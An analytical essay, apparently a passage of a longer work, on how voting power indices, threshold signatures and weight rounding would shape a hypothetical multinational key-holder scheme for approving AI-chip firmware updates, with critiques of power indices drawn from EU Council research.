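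Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues point out this general mismatch and name an alternative that avoids it, the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value. It uses the Banzhaf index between blocs and the Shapley-Shubik index within them. Under this value, the United States gets 45.8% and its allies get 20.8% each, for a total of 87.5%.

Which method is better depends on how firmly the allies have committed themselves. If a treaty bound them to follow an internal vote, multiplying the two absolute indices would be better. The Owen value suits a looser alliance, where the United States could demand more because it has more ways to pass an update without one of its partners.

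Smaller states in a joint seat would face the same question. Most members of the International Monetary Fund already share a seat on its Executive Board, and Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues note that ordinary indices can't show how much power a country has within its group. They propose an index that counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, on the theory that winners want to share the prize with as few others as possible. That theory, like the prize model in general, fits chip rules poorly. Without the groups and at a 50% threshold, the index gives no power to 111 of the 188 countries in their study.

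### Two rivals who never agree

Now suppose there is no bloc, but the United States and China always take opposite sides. This leaves 32 of the 64 coalitions. At a threshold of 67, only four of them win:

| Who signs | Total weight |
|---|---|
| US, EU, Japan, South Korea | 70 |
| US, EU, Japan, joint seat | 67 |
| US, EU, Japan, South Korea, joint seat | 75 |
| China, EU, Japan, South Korea, joint seat | 70 |

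The European Union and Japan belong to all four, so each has a veto in practice. If the European Union refuses, the American side can reach at most 55 votes and the Chinese side 50. If Japan refuses, the limits are 63 and 58.

The United States and China lose most of their influence if they always oppose each other. The other four holders can sign or refuse in 16 ways. In 13 of these the update fails whichever rival supports it, and in one, where all four sign, it passes either way. In the remaining two, it passes if the United States supports it but fails if China does, and the reverse never happens.

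Deadlock is more likely when the two states always oppose each other, because only 12.5% of coalitions then win, compared with 27% when everyone decides independently. When both states sign, 13 of the 16 combinations of the other holders are enough to pass the update.

The threshold determines how much the rivalry obstructs signing. At 51, 14 of the 32 coalitions still win, and neither the European Union nor Japan has a practical veto, so a renewal could pass fairly often despite the rivalry. At 75, the only winning coalition is everyone except China. At 76 and above, nothing can pass.

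Voting theorists have studied a milder conflict, in which two voters don't cooperate even when they want the same result. *Computing Banzhaf–Coleman and Shapley–Shubik power indices with incompatible players* (Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and Fiestras-Janeiro, 2015) gives methods for calculating both indices in such cases. If the United States and China never signed together but could both refuse, the same four coalitions would win at a threshold of 67, because the other holders have only 45 votes in total.

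Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) prove in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* that some kinds of quarrel increase a quarreller's power on any proposed measure of voting power. This could give a state a reason to join a coalition and sabotage it from within. With chip keys, a government might promise its signature and then withhold it shortly before the firmware expires.

### A council of two

If only the United States and China held keys and both had to sign, each would have an absolute Banzhaf index of 50% and half of the power. Of the four possible coalitions, only the one containing both states would win, and it would never form if they always disagreed.

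A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes close to this case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. MIRI wants a global halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans.

The council can take a "proactive" decision only by consensus, and treaty amendments need consensus too. The other parties can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them, so those parties have no voting power. The council could add members later. If the consensus rule stayed in place, a third member would lower the absolute Banzhaf index of each of the first two from 50% to 25%.

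Decisions by the treaty's technical body stand unless a council member vetoes them, so silence counts as consent, whereas under a signing threshold it counts as refusal. In an emergency, the body's director can immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, so either country could let an urgent restriction expire by withholding its approval.

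In other cases, a deadlock keeps the existing limits in force. This suits a treaty meant to stop development, and it avoids the shutdown that would follow if firmware expired. But the limits could become too loose as AI methods improved, and either country could block an attempt to tighten them.

The consensus rule also applies to inspections of suspected secret sites, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts. As a last resort, the draft allows states to sabotage or attack facilities that are developing superintelligence.

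Scher and colleagues mention chip keys only as an option for making withdrawal harder, and the draft doesn't rely on them. New chips could have hardware locks that need continuing approval from several parties. If a state left, the others could stop approving its chips.

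## Can a signature check on a chip reproduce the agreed voting rule?

Every calculation so far assumes that chips apply the voting rule the states negotiated. A treaty can give the United States 30 votes, but a basic signature check only establishes whether a signature is valid. Engineers can make the check account for votes in three ways. The chip can check each holder's signature and add up the signers' votes. The holders can divide one signing key into shares, with more shares for those with more votes. Finally, a newer kind of signature can include a short proof of the signers' total votes.

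All three can reproduce a simple weighted vote exactly. But dividing a key into shares gives designers a reason to use smaller numbers, and reducing them carelessly changes who has power.

### Adding up weights on the chip

Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode counts valid signers until it reaches *k*. It needs only a small change to handle weighted votes. The chip stores a weight beside each public key and adds that weight to a running total, instead of adding one. Skipping repeated signers then matters even more, because otherwise the United States could attach its signature three times and pass an update alone with 90 votes.

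The same list of weights can be used with several thresholds, such as 67 for new rules and 51 for renewals. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold for changing a parameter within a set range than for updating the whole system.

They want signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge. ML-DSA, the main US standard of this kind, has signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes and no built-in way to merge several into one, according to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026). A chip would therefore check up to six separate signatures, which together take less than 28 kilobytes, a small amount of data for an update that arrives every few months.

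Anyone who receives the update can see whose signatures are attached. The list may leave out some supporters, because an update that already has 67 votes doesn't need any more. But the list makes cheating easier to trace, because a holder that signs a stricter version and then quietly renews the old one leaves its signature on the renewal as evidence.

### Dividing one key into shares

With a shared key, the chip stores a single public key and checks a single signature. The usual method picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the private key, and each share is another point on it. For a threshold of nine shares, the polynomial has degree 8, so any nine shares determine it, while eight reveal nothing about the key. The holders use their shares to make partial signatures, which combine into one ordinary signature, so they never need to put the private key together.

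The designers give a holder more votes by giving it more shares. Das, Camacho and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold Signatures from Inner Product Argument*, call this virtualization, because a holder with 30 shares acts as 30 signers. The work grows with the total number of shares. This is a serious problem for a blockchain such as Ethereum, which has more than 500,000 validators, but not for six states with 100 votes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Trust*, add that any change in the weights requires new keys, and that holders with many keys are more exposed to theft.

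The finished signature looks the same no matter which holders took part. This could protect a small state from pressure over how it voted, but it would also hide which holder helped renew an outdated version.

Sharing an ML-DSA key is harder than sharing older kinds of key. An ML-DSA signer makes a candidate signature and discards it if it fails a test that depends on the private key. When the key exists only as shares, the holders must exchange messages to run that test. *TALUS* (2026) reports that the schemes with few rounds of messages work for only a handful of parties, while those for many parties need many rounds per signature. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), another approach works for any threshold but produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes. A standard ML-DSA check would not accept these signatures, and each is larger than five separate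 signatures of the standard's middle size. In the six-holder example, no update at a threshold of 67 needs more than five separate signatures.

### Proving the total weight

In the scheme of Das and colleagues, each holder has one key, regardless of the holder's weight. Someone combines the holders' signatures into a single 536-byte signature, which a computer verified in about 8 milliseconds. Neither the size nor the verification time depends on the number of signers.

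The proof uses a list with one digit per holder, 1 if it signed and 0 if it didn't. For the United States, China and Japan, the list is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Multiplying each digit by the holder's weight and adding the results gives 67. Applying the same digits to the public keys gives a combined key, which the combined signature must match. The proof shows that both calculations used the same list and that the list contains only 0s and 1s. If other numbers were allowed, the United States could put a 3 in its own place and claim 90 votes, as it could by attaching its signature three times.

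The basic version doesn't name the signers, but Das and colleagues describe a variant that does, and a way to prove that a particular holder signed. *hinTS*, a related scheme by Garg, Jain and colleagues, takes 17.5 milliseconds to verify a signature, can handle more general rules than a weighted vote, and lets the threshold change later without new keys.

Both schemes rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) finds that most threshold signatures in use have the same weakness.

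| | Separate signatures | Shares of one key | Proof of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | Each holder's public key and weight | One public key | One short verification key |
| What the chip checks | Up to six signatures | One signature | One signature with a proof |
| Does it show who signed? | Yes | No | Only in some versions |
| What a change of weights requires | A new list of weights | New shares for the holders | A new verification key, computed from public information |
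| Quantum-resistant version | Available | Possible, with limits | Not in these two schemes |

For six holders, separate signatures look like the best choice. The compact schemes save a lot when thousands of parties sign, but here they would save a chip only a few checks every few months. States might still prefer a shared key if they want to keep their votes secret.

### Smaller numbers with the same power

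A shared key is easier to run with fewer shares, so its designers would want to replace 100 votes with a smaller number of shares. The new shares reproduce the old voting rule if and only if the same coalitions win. Every holder then keeps the same power on every index, even if the new numbers look very different.

Thresholds of 67 and 34 give the six holders the same power indices but let different coalitions win, so matching indices don't prove that a signature check reproduces the agreed voting rule.

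At a threshold of 67, the holders could use the equivalent weights given earlier (4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1) as shares in a 9-of-13 scheme. The six minimal winning coalitions each have exactly 9 shares, and no losing coalition has more than 8. The European Union and Japan have 2 shares each, which makes their equal power obvious.

No scheme with fewer than 13 shares would work:

- South Korea and the joint seat are both sometimes pivotal, so each needs at least 1 share.
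- The European Union or Japan can complete a coalition with the United States and China, but South Korea or the joint seat alone can't. The European Union and Japan therefore need at least 2 each.
- China can complete a coalition with the United States, South Korea and the joint seat, but the European Union can't, so China needs at least 3.
- The United States can complete a coalition with the European Union, Japan and South Korea, but China can't, so the United States needs at least 4.

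### How rounding moves power

As a shortcut, a designer might divide every weight by five and round. This gives 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 20. The threshold of 67 becomes 13.4, which rounds up to 14.

| Holder | Original votes | Exact shares (9 of 13) | Rounded shares (14 of 20) | Banzhaf share, original and exact | Banzhaf share, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 4 | 6 | 32.6% | 29.5% |
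| China | 25 | 3 | 5 | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| European Union | 20 | 2 | 4 | 15.2% | 15.9% |
| Japan | 12 | 2 | 2 | 15.2% | 11.4% |
| South Korea | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| Joint seat | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6.5% | 6.8% |

Japan's power falls by a quarter and South Korea's rises by three quarters, even though the rounded shares look closer to the original votes than the exact shares do. Only two coalitions have changed. One is the United States, China and Japan, and the other is the United States, the European Union, Japan and the joint seat. Each had exactly 67 votes and now has 13 shares, one too few.

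Lowering the threshold to 13 would restore these two but also admit three others that have 63 or 65 votes and should lose. No threshold makes the rounded shares match the original rule.

The same rounded shares work for renewals, however. The threshold of 51 becomes 11 of 20, and the same 30 coalitions win as before. Rounding can therefore change which coalitions win at one threshold but not at another. A computer can instantly compare all 64 coalitions of six holders, so designers should always check.

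### What weight-reduction methods guarantee

Blockchains face this problem on a much larger scale, with thousands of participants and billions of units of weight. Tonkikh and Freitas (2023), in *Swiper*, present a fast program that replaces large weights with small whole numbers, which they call tickets. It can guarantee any of three properties:

- **Weight restriction:** any group with less than a chosen share of the weight gets less than a chosen share of the tickets.
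- **Weight qualification:** any group with more than a chosen share of the weight gets more than a chosen share of the tickets.
- **Weight separation:** any group above an upper limit gets more tickets than any group below a lower limit.

These properties suit a system that must withstand attackers who control a limited share of the weight. Preserving voting power is a stricter requirement. Suppose chip designers asked only for weight restriction, so that no group with less than 67% of the votes could get 75% of the tickets. The smallest solution has three tickets, one each for the United States, China and the European Union. A signature would need all three tickets, so no coalition with less than 67% of the votes could pass an update. But those three holders would each have a veto, and the other three would have no power.

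Something similar happened when Tonkikh and Freitas applied their program to real data from the Aptos blockchain, which had 104 participants. In one setting it gave out only 27 tickets, so at least 77 participants got none. This doesn't matter if the aim is to stop an attacker from forging signatures, but it would matter very much to a state that got no tickets.

Weight separation comes closer to what a treaty needs, but it guarantees nothing about groups between the two limits. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) describes the same kind of gap in another method, where coalitions between two thresholds are neither authorised nor unauthorised. A gap is harmless if no coalition falls inside it. At a threshold of 67, the heaviest losing coalition has 65 votes, so limits just above 65 and just below 67 would preserve the rule exactly.

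The guaranteed size of the solution is then much less impressive. Tonkikh and Freitas prove that a solution exists with at most this many tickets:

T ≤ n × (α + β)(1 − α) / (β − α)

Here *n* is the number of holders, and α and β are the lower and upper limits as fractions of the total weight. With six holders and limits close to 0.65 and 0.67, the formula gives about 139 tickets, more than the original 100 votes. The actual minimum is 13. The formula has to work for every possible set of weights, so searching for the exact minimum is better for a small group.

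There is also a version with an exact threshold, which adds an exchange of messages among the signers. But a chip checks only the finished signature, so it would probably have to rely on the signers having followed that procedure.

### When one set of weights is not enough

Some voting rules can't be written as a single weighted vote at all. Suppose a renewal needs at least 50 votes and at least three holders. Consider four possible coalitions in the six-holder example:

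| Who signs | Votes | Number of holders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Japan, South Korea | 50 | 3 | Wins |
| China, EU, joint seat | 50 | 3 | Wins |
| US, China | 55 | 2 | Loses |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, joint seat | 45 | 4 | Loses |

Each of the six holders appears once in the two winning coalitions and once in the two losing ones, so both pairs have the same total weight, whatever weights are chosen. If new weights and a single threshold gave the same results, the winning pair would total at least twice the threshold and the losing pair less than twice the threshold. Equal totals cannot meet both conditions, so no such weights exist.

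(This would be a poor rule to adopt, because two opposing halves could each renew a different version. It just keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Other double majorities can be reduced to one test. The earlier rule of 67 votes and at least four holders is equivalent to a 13-of-19 scheme with 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 shares. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, note that a single weighted vote is always enough for five or fewer members if they can be ranked from most to least useful to a coalition. A rule that combines votes with a count of holders always allows such a ranking.

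If the two tests favour different holders, a single set of weights can fail to reproduce the rule even with only four holders. Suppose two holders make chips, two have large populations, and an update needs one from each pair. The four can form two mixed pairs that both win, but the two chip makers lose together, as do the two populous holders. The same argument therefore applies.

A chip that checks separate signatures can easily apply both tests. It uses the same list of signers to total their votes and count how many signed, and accepts the update only if both numbers are high enough.

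With shared keys, the chip could require signatures from two keys, one whose shares are allocated by votes and another with one share per holder. But it couldn't check whether the same holders had used both. Japan could count toward the required number of holders for an update while withholding its 12 votes, which the treaty would not allow.

A single key can also enforce a complicated rule if the designers split it differently. They list every minimal blocking group, meaning a group that can stop an update but couldn't if any member left. They then make one piece of the key for each group and give a copy to all its members. A winning coalition has all the pieces because it includes someone from every blocking group, while a losing coalition lacks at least one piece. The six-holder example at a threshold of 67 has ten such groups, so it would need ten pieces. This method works for any voting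 rule, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly as more holders join.

### How many weighted rules does Lisbon need?

The Lisbon rule combines a double majority with a blocking clause. Kurz and Napel found that, for the 28 members of 2014, expressing it takes a minimum of three weighted rules if both "and" and "or" can connect them. The "or" comes from the blocking clause, which lets 25 states pass a proposal whatever their population.

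Without "or", the rule needs at least seven weighted rules, and a proposal must pass all of them. Kurz and Napel had found no real voting body that needed more than three. They proved the minimum of seven by finding seven losing coalitions where the members of any two can be rearranged into two winning coalitions, as in the example above. A single weighted rule that accepts every winning coalition can therefore reject only one of the seven, so each needs its own rule.

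The best known version of the EU Council's voting rule used 13,368 weighted rules until *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) reduced the number to 24. *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* (Kober and Weltge, 2020) raised the proven minimum from seven to eight. The smallest number of rules needed with 2014 populations is therefore between 8 and 24. With Britain removed and 2018 populations, Chen and colleagues could show only that it is between 8 and 1,362.

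The clause that causes all this complexity adds only 10 winning coalitions to more than 30 million. A clause can barely affect anyone's power and still make a rule much harder to express in a restricted form. A chip that checks separate signatures doesn't have this problem, because its program can use "or" as easily as "and".

The population test would be a bigger problem for a shared key. Kurz and Napel calculated the smallest whole-number weights that reproduce the test exactly. Germany's weight is 4,659,052, and the weights of all 28 states total about 29 million. Researchers often round populations to the nearest thousand to simplify calculations, but Kurz and Napel point out that this changes which coalitions win. A shared key would need millions of shares to avoid such errors, whereas a chip that adds up weights could use the exact populations.

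## How well do these indices predict real influence?

Even if chips apply the agreed rule exactly, the indices only measure how often a key holder's signature could decide the result. A state has influence in the ordinary sense if holding a key brings the rules closer to what it wants. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how much the indices reveal about that kind of influence.

### Governments with known preferences

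Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, give two reasons to avoid the indices. The indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that "generate unstable and misleading results", and no index, however sophisticated, can account for who sets the agenda. Garrett and Tsebelis call these problems "congenital" and recommend non-cooperative game theory, which models the moves each player can make and what each expects the others to do.

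To illustrate the first objection, suppose the six holders disagree only about how tightly to limit the training of AI models. On a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (no training), the European Union prefers 90, the joint seat 80, Japan 70, South Korea 60, China 40 and the United States 10. The signing threshold is 67.

When someone proposes a stricter rule, the strictest holders support it first. The European Union, the joint seat, Japan and South Korea have 45 votes, and China brings the total to 70, so a stricter rule passes exactly when China supports it. A looser rule passes exactly when Japan supports it, because the United States, China and South Korea have only 63 votes without Japan. The United States has the highest Banzhaf index, 46.9%, but its opinion never affects the result. The index overstates U.S. influence because the United States' preference is at one end of the scale.

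Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that the indices leave out preferences on purpose. The indices treat the rule as "an empty shell", as someone writing a constitution should, because governments change and their alliances vary by subject. Britain and Spain might disagree about fishing but agree on something else. A state's actual power then combines the power it gets from the rule with whatever it gains or loses, relative to that benchmark, from the current pattern of agreement.

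They support this with a proof about a "strategic" measure that other researchers had designed to meet Garrett and Tsebelis's objections. That measure treats policies as points in a space. It compares the average distance between the outcome and a voter's preferred point with the same average for a voter who has no power. If all positions are equally likely and the space is perfectly symmetric, the measure equals the absolute Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant. The Banzhaf index is therefore equivalent to the strategic measure with all information about preferences removed, and the dispute is about whether to remove that information.

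There is a good case for using the ordinary Banzhaf index for the EU Council. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared it with three variants that draw on empirical data. The variants' averages moved towards the ordinary index, which suggests that no single ordering of governments or issues dominates the Council's work.

Decisions about chip keys lack this variety. Holders would face nearly the same question at every update, so a state at one end of the scale could stay there for years. Negotiators would also know which state they represent and roughly what it wants. The reply is more convincing over a longer period, because one election could reverse the US position, and a state that trails in AI might want different rules once it leads. It would be unwise to assign votes for twenty years on the assumption that today's disagreements will last.

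### Who drafts the firmware

The second objection matters at least as much, because someone has to write each update before anyone can sign it. Suppose one holder drafts the update and the others can only sign or refuse. Each signs if the draft is closer to its preferred limit than the outcome if the update fails. The drafter therefore proposes the whole-number limit closest to its own preference that can still get 67 votes.

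| Drafter | Limit it prefers | Limit it gets if a failed vote leaves training unlimited | Limit it gets if a failed vote stops the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| China | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| South Korea | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Japan | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Joint seat | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| European Union | 90 | 79 | 90 |

The weights and threshold are the same in every row, so the indices are too. Yet the limit in the third column ranges from 10 to 79, depending only on who drafts it. The United States never decides a vote, but as the drafter it gets exactly the limit it wants, because everyone else prefers a loose limit to none. If expired firmware stops the chips, which is equivalent to a limit of 100, the best limit the United States can get is 41, because it then needs Japan's signature, and Japan would rather have no training than a limit below 40.

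Felsenthal and Machover answer that analysts can combine several simple voting rules into one that includes other institutions. In the six-holder example, we could add an independent drafter as a seventh participant whose consent every update needs. The drafter would be pivotal in 17 of 64 cases, or 26.6%, and the absolute index of the United States would halve to 23.4%. This captures the drafter's power to withhold an update but not the power to choose what it contains, and that second power produced the differences in the table.

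The economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén measure a participant's power by how much the outcome responds, on average, when that participant's preferred policy changes. Their measure assumes that preferences are random and that all participants act strategically. *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* applies it to the EU's consultation procedure, in which the European Commission makes a proposal that the Council can accept by qualified majority but amend only unanimously.

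If the Commission's preferences are independent of the governments' but come from the same distribution, the relative power of Council members is close to what the standard indices give. If the Commission instead shares the Council's median position, their relative power differs substantially from the indices. The indices count every case in which a government is pivotal, including those where the Commission can pass its preferred policy whatever that government's exact position. A technical body that drafted firmware and tried to stay near the middle of the six holders would resemble a Commission that shares the Council's median position.

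Napel and Widgrén (2009), in *Strategic A Priori Power in the European Union's Codecision Procedure*, examine laws that the Council and the European Parliament must both approve. For these laws, the standard indices wrongly count cases in which a government is pivotal in the Council but Parliament determines the outcome, and cases in which the two institutions block each other and nothing changes. These two errors roughly cancel for most governments, but Napel and Widgrén warn that this may be a coincidence and could change with a new procedure or another enlargement.

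A simpler refinement still counts coalitions but drops those that an agenda-setter makes implausible. Petróczy and Csató describe a 2024 model by Kleinowski that does this for the EU Council by accounting for the Commission's role in making proposals. For chip keys, the most obvious coalitions to drop are those in which the drafter refuses to sign its own draft. If the United States wrote every update, 50% of the remaining coalitions would win at a threshold of 67, compared with 27% of all coalitions, and China would be pivotal in 62.5% of cases instead of 34.4%. If the European Union wrote every update, only 37.5% of the remaining coalitions would win.

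### Elections that are not coin tosses

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the coin-toss assumption on real elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). If citizens voted by coin toss, the typical percentage margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so its typical margin would be about a sixth of Vermont's.

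"Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work" fitted a curve to the margin in each US state for every presidential election from 1960 to 2000, assuming that the margin is proportional to *n* raised to some power, where *n* is the number of voters. Coin tossing predicts a power of −0.5, while a power of 0 would mean that the number of voters makes no difference. The best fit was −0.16, which would make California's typical margin 56% of Vermont's. State legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections gave similar results, and the data as a whole suggest a power of about −0.1.

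Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from each presidential election and then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random among the states. The best fit for these artificial states was −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. The simulation suggests that real elections depart from this prediction because national, regional and state-wide swings move many voters in the same direction.

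Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair and that Penrose's square-root weights are unfair to citizens of large states. Taken literally, their results imply weights proportional to population to the power of 0.9, though they hesitate to recommend this. Those weights would give China 56% of the votes among the five holders with fixed populations, compared with 39% under square-root weights.

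Defenders again reply that the assumption describes the voting rule, not how people vote. Leech (2003) argues in *The utility of the voting power approach* that every combination of votes counts once because each voter has the right to choose freely. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations as equally likely. They agree that a constitution shouldn't give Utah extra votes just because its elections are lopsided. But the votes of people from the same country are correlated in every system they examined, so this is a lasting feature of elections that constitution-makers should consider. Gelman and colleagues have the better argument about how to weight countries of different sizes.

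However, the title of their paper is broader than its evidence, which concerns how citizens vote within a state or district. They accept the usual calculation of a state's chance of deciding the Electoral College result and approximate it by the state's share of electoral votes. Their findings therefore undermine the square-root rule but do not affect the count of coalitions among six governments.

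### Measurement without a theory

Max Albert made a more fundamental criticism in his 2003 paper "The voting power approach: Measurement without theory". He argued that the approach makes no predictions that observation could refute, so political scientists can safely ignore it. He also rejected its starting point, the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing is known about them.

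Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, reply that the theory's main purpose is to help design rules. By giving France and Italy the same number of votes, the EU could equalise the power they got from the rule, but not their influence in practice. The theory shows how to achieve a chosen distribution of that power, equal or unequal, but choosing the distribution is a political decision.

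They also offer a prediction from 2001, when they warned that a Council of 27 would tend towards paralysis unless the EU greatly lowered the Nice threshold. This meets Albert's demand for a testable claim, but the prediction did not hold up well. The threshold stayed in force until 2014, and the Council kept passing laws. A weaker version, that negotiations became slower and harder, might still be true, but checking it would require knowing which proposals the Commission never made because they had no chance of passing.

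Albert asks why we should assign equal probabilities to combinations of votes when we could assign them to the number of yes votes. With 20 voters, the second approach gives every total from 0 to 20 a probability of 1/21. Felsenthal and Machover find this irrational. All 20 can vote yes in only one way, but exactly ten can do so in 184,756 ways, so someone who knew nothing about the voters should not bet on the two results at the same odds.

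This reply is too quick, because someone who knows nothing about the voters also doesn't know whether they tend to agree, and the Shapley-Shubik index makes the assumption Albert describes. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, similarly object that the results depend on how the analyst divides the future into possible cases. The choice matters greatly for a rule like the UN Security Council's, but little for six keys at a threshold of 67.

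### Do votes bring money?

Nobody can observe voting power directly, so Kauppi, Widgren and Carrillo (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, studied an outcome it should affect. They compared each member state's share of the EU budget from 1976 to 2001 with its voting power and with measures of need. Most of the budget goes back to member states as payments for farming and poorer regions.

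Kauppi and Widgrén attributed at least 60% of EU budget spending to governments' voting power and the other 40% to the EU's declared policies. When they used measures of power that allow governments to have similar preferences and vote together, power could explain as much as 90%. Antonakakis and colleagues cite their 2007 follow-up, in which voting power accounts for almost 90% of the variation in budget shares.

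*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) extended the data to 2012 and found a smaller role for power. It measured need by each country's share of EU farm production and its income per person relative to the EU average. It also used different statistical methods and replaced the Shapley-Shubik index with the nucleolus, a way of dividing a prize so that no participant has an objection the others can't answer.

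The two measures differ when, for example, one voter has a veto and needs the support of either of two others. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the veto holder two thirds and the others a sixth each. The nucleolus gives the veto holder everything, because the other two compete to join it until one accepts almost nothing. In the six-holder example at a threshold of 75, only the United States has a veto, so the nucleolus gives it 100%, compared with a Shapley-Shubik index of 41.7%. Zaporozhets and colleagues still find that power matters for the budget, but the estimate depends on how one measures power.

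Voting power predicted spending poorly in a test on new data. In *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU* (2006), Widgrén used it to estimate that the ten countries that joined in 2004 would cost the EU budget 20.1 billion euros. The actual figure for 2005 was more than 15 billion lower. Widgrén explains that the existing members had set the spending framework for 2000 to 2006 before the new ones could vote, and that payments to the new members were rising towards the prediction. This is plausible, but accepting it means accepting much of Garrett and Tsebelis's case, because those who had set the framework could limit what members gained from later votes.

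The budget studies have two other limitations. Governments negotiated their voting weights as well as their budget shares, so a state with a strong bargaining position may have obtained both without one causing the other. Also, a budget is divided among states, so even a strong link between votes and money would be little evidence of whether votes shape a rule that applies to everyone.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants with blocks of votes traded support in supervised chat rooms that removed most other political forces. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, but vote shares did not. The result suggests that the indices work when people have little besides votes to bargain with, but governments negotiating over AI would have much more.

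### A council that rarely votes no

Governments on the EU Council rarely oppose a law openly. Since the mid-1990s, the Council has adopted roughly two thirds to four fifths of its laws, depending on the period, with no recorded votes against or abstentions.

Neither probability model predicts nearly this much unanimity. Under the Nice rules with 27 members, about 2.7 million coalitions could pass a proposal, and only one of them contained every government. If each government voted by coin toss, fewer than one in two million adopted laws would be unanimous. If all governments shared one random probability of voting yes, the figure would be about 13%, which is still far too low.

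The voting record shows that the models describe governments' voting poorly, but voting weights may still matter. As Widgrén puts it, governments bargain "in the shadow of a vote". A government that expects to lose may accept a small concession and then vote yes, which looks the same in the record as if it had agreed from the start. Proposals that would fail rarely reach a vote, so most successful blocking is also missing from the record. The signatures on a firmware update would be equally ambiguous, since a valid signature proves only that the key holder signed.

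### States that can leave

The indices also assume that an outvoted holder accepts the result, but a state that can make its own AI chips could instead build them without the mechanism.

Under the invented preferences used earlier, the European Union could draft a limit of 79 and pass it with 70 votes over US opposition. But if the United States would rather leave than accept a limit above 30, the agreement would lose the country whose companies design most of the leading chips. To prevent that, the European Union might draft a limit of 30 instead. The United States would still refuse to sign, but it would stay in the agreement. The United States would have lowered the limit from 79 to 30 without ever being pivotal.

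Such a threat depends on what a state would lose by leaving. The remaining holders could let the firmware on a departing state's chips expire, so that state would need enough replacements before it left. China already makes its own AI chips, and the more it can produce, the more other holders would have to consider its wishes, even though its weight stays at 25. Control of a scarce component could have a similar effect. South Korea has only 8 votes in the example, but its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. The joint seat might have only its 5 votes to bargain with.

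### Results that don't depend on preferences

The findings about who has a veto and which holders are powerless do not depend on what states want or how they bargain, as long as the states stay in the agreement. With the preferences above, the United States never decides a vote at a threshold of 67, but at 71 no stricter rule can pass without it. The joint seat is powerless at a threshold of 95, although the states behind it could still gain influence by drafting updates.

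Any coalition with 67 votes also has 51, so every update that passes at the higher threshold would also pass at the lower one. The size of the increase is less certain, because the estimated rise in the chance of passing, from 27% to 47%, assumes that each holder votes by tossing a coin. If each of two rules accepts coalitions that the other rejects, which one passes more updates can depend on which holders tend to agree. For example, a rule that requires any four holders would reject the United States, China and the European Union, which together have 75 votes, but accept the four smallest holders, which have 45.

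The indices are least reliable as forecasts for holders that have some power but no veto. At a threshold of 67, for example, the European Union and Japan both have an absolute Banzhaf index of 21.9%. With the preferences above, though, Japan would decide every vote on loosening the rules, and the European Union would decide none.
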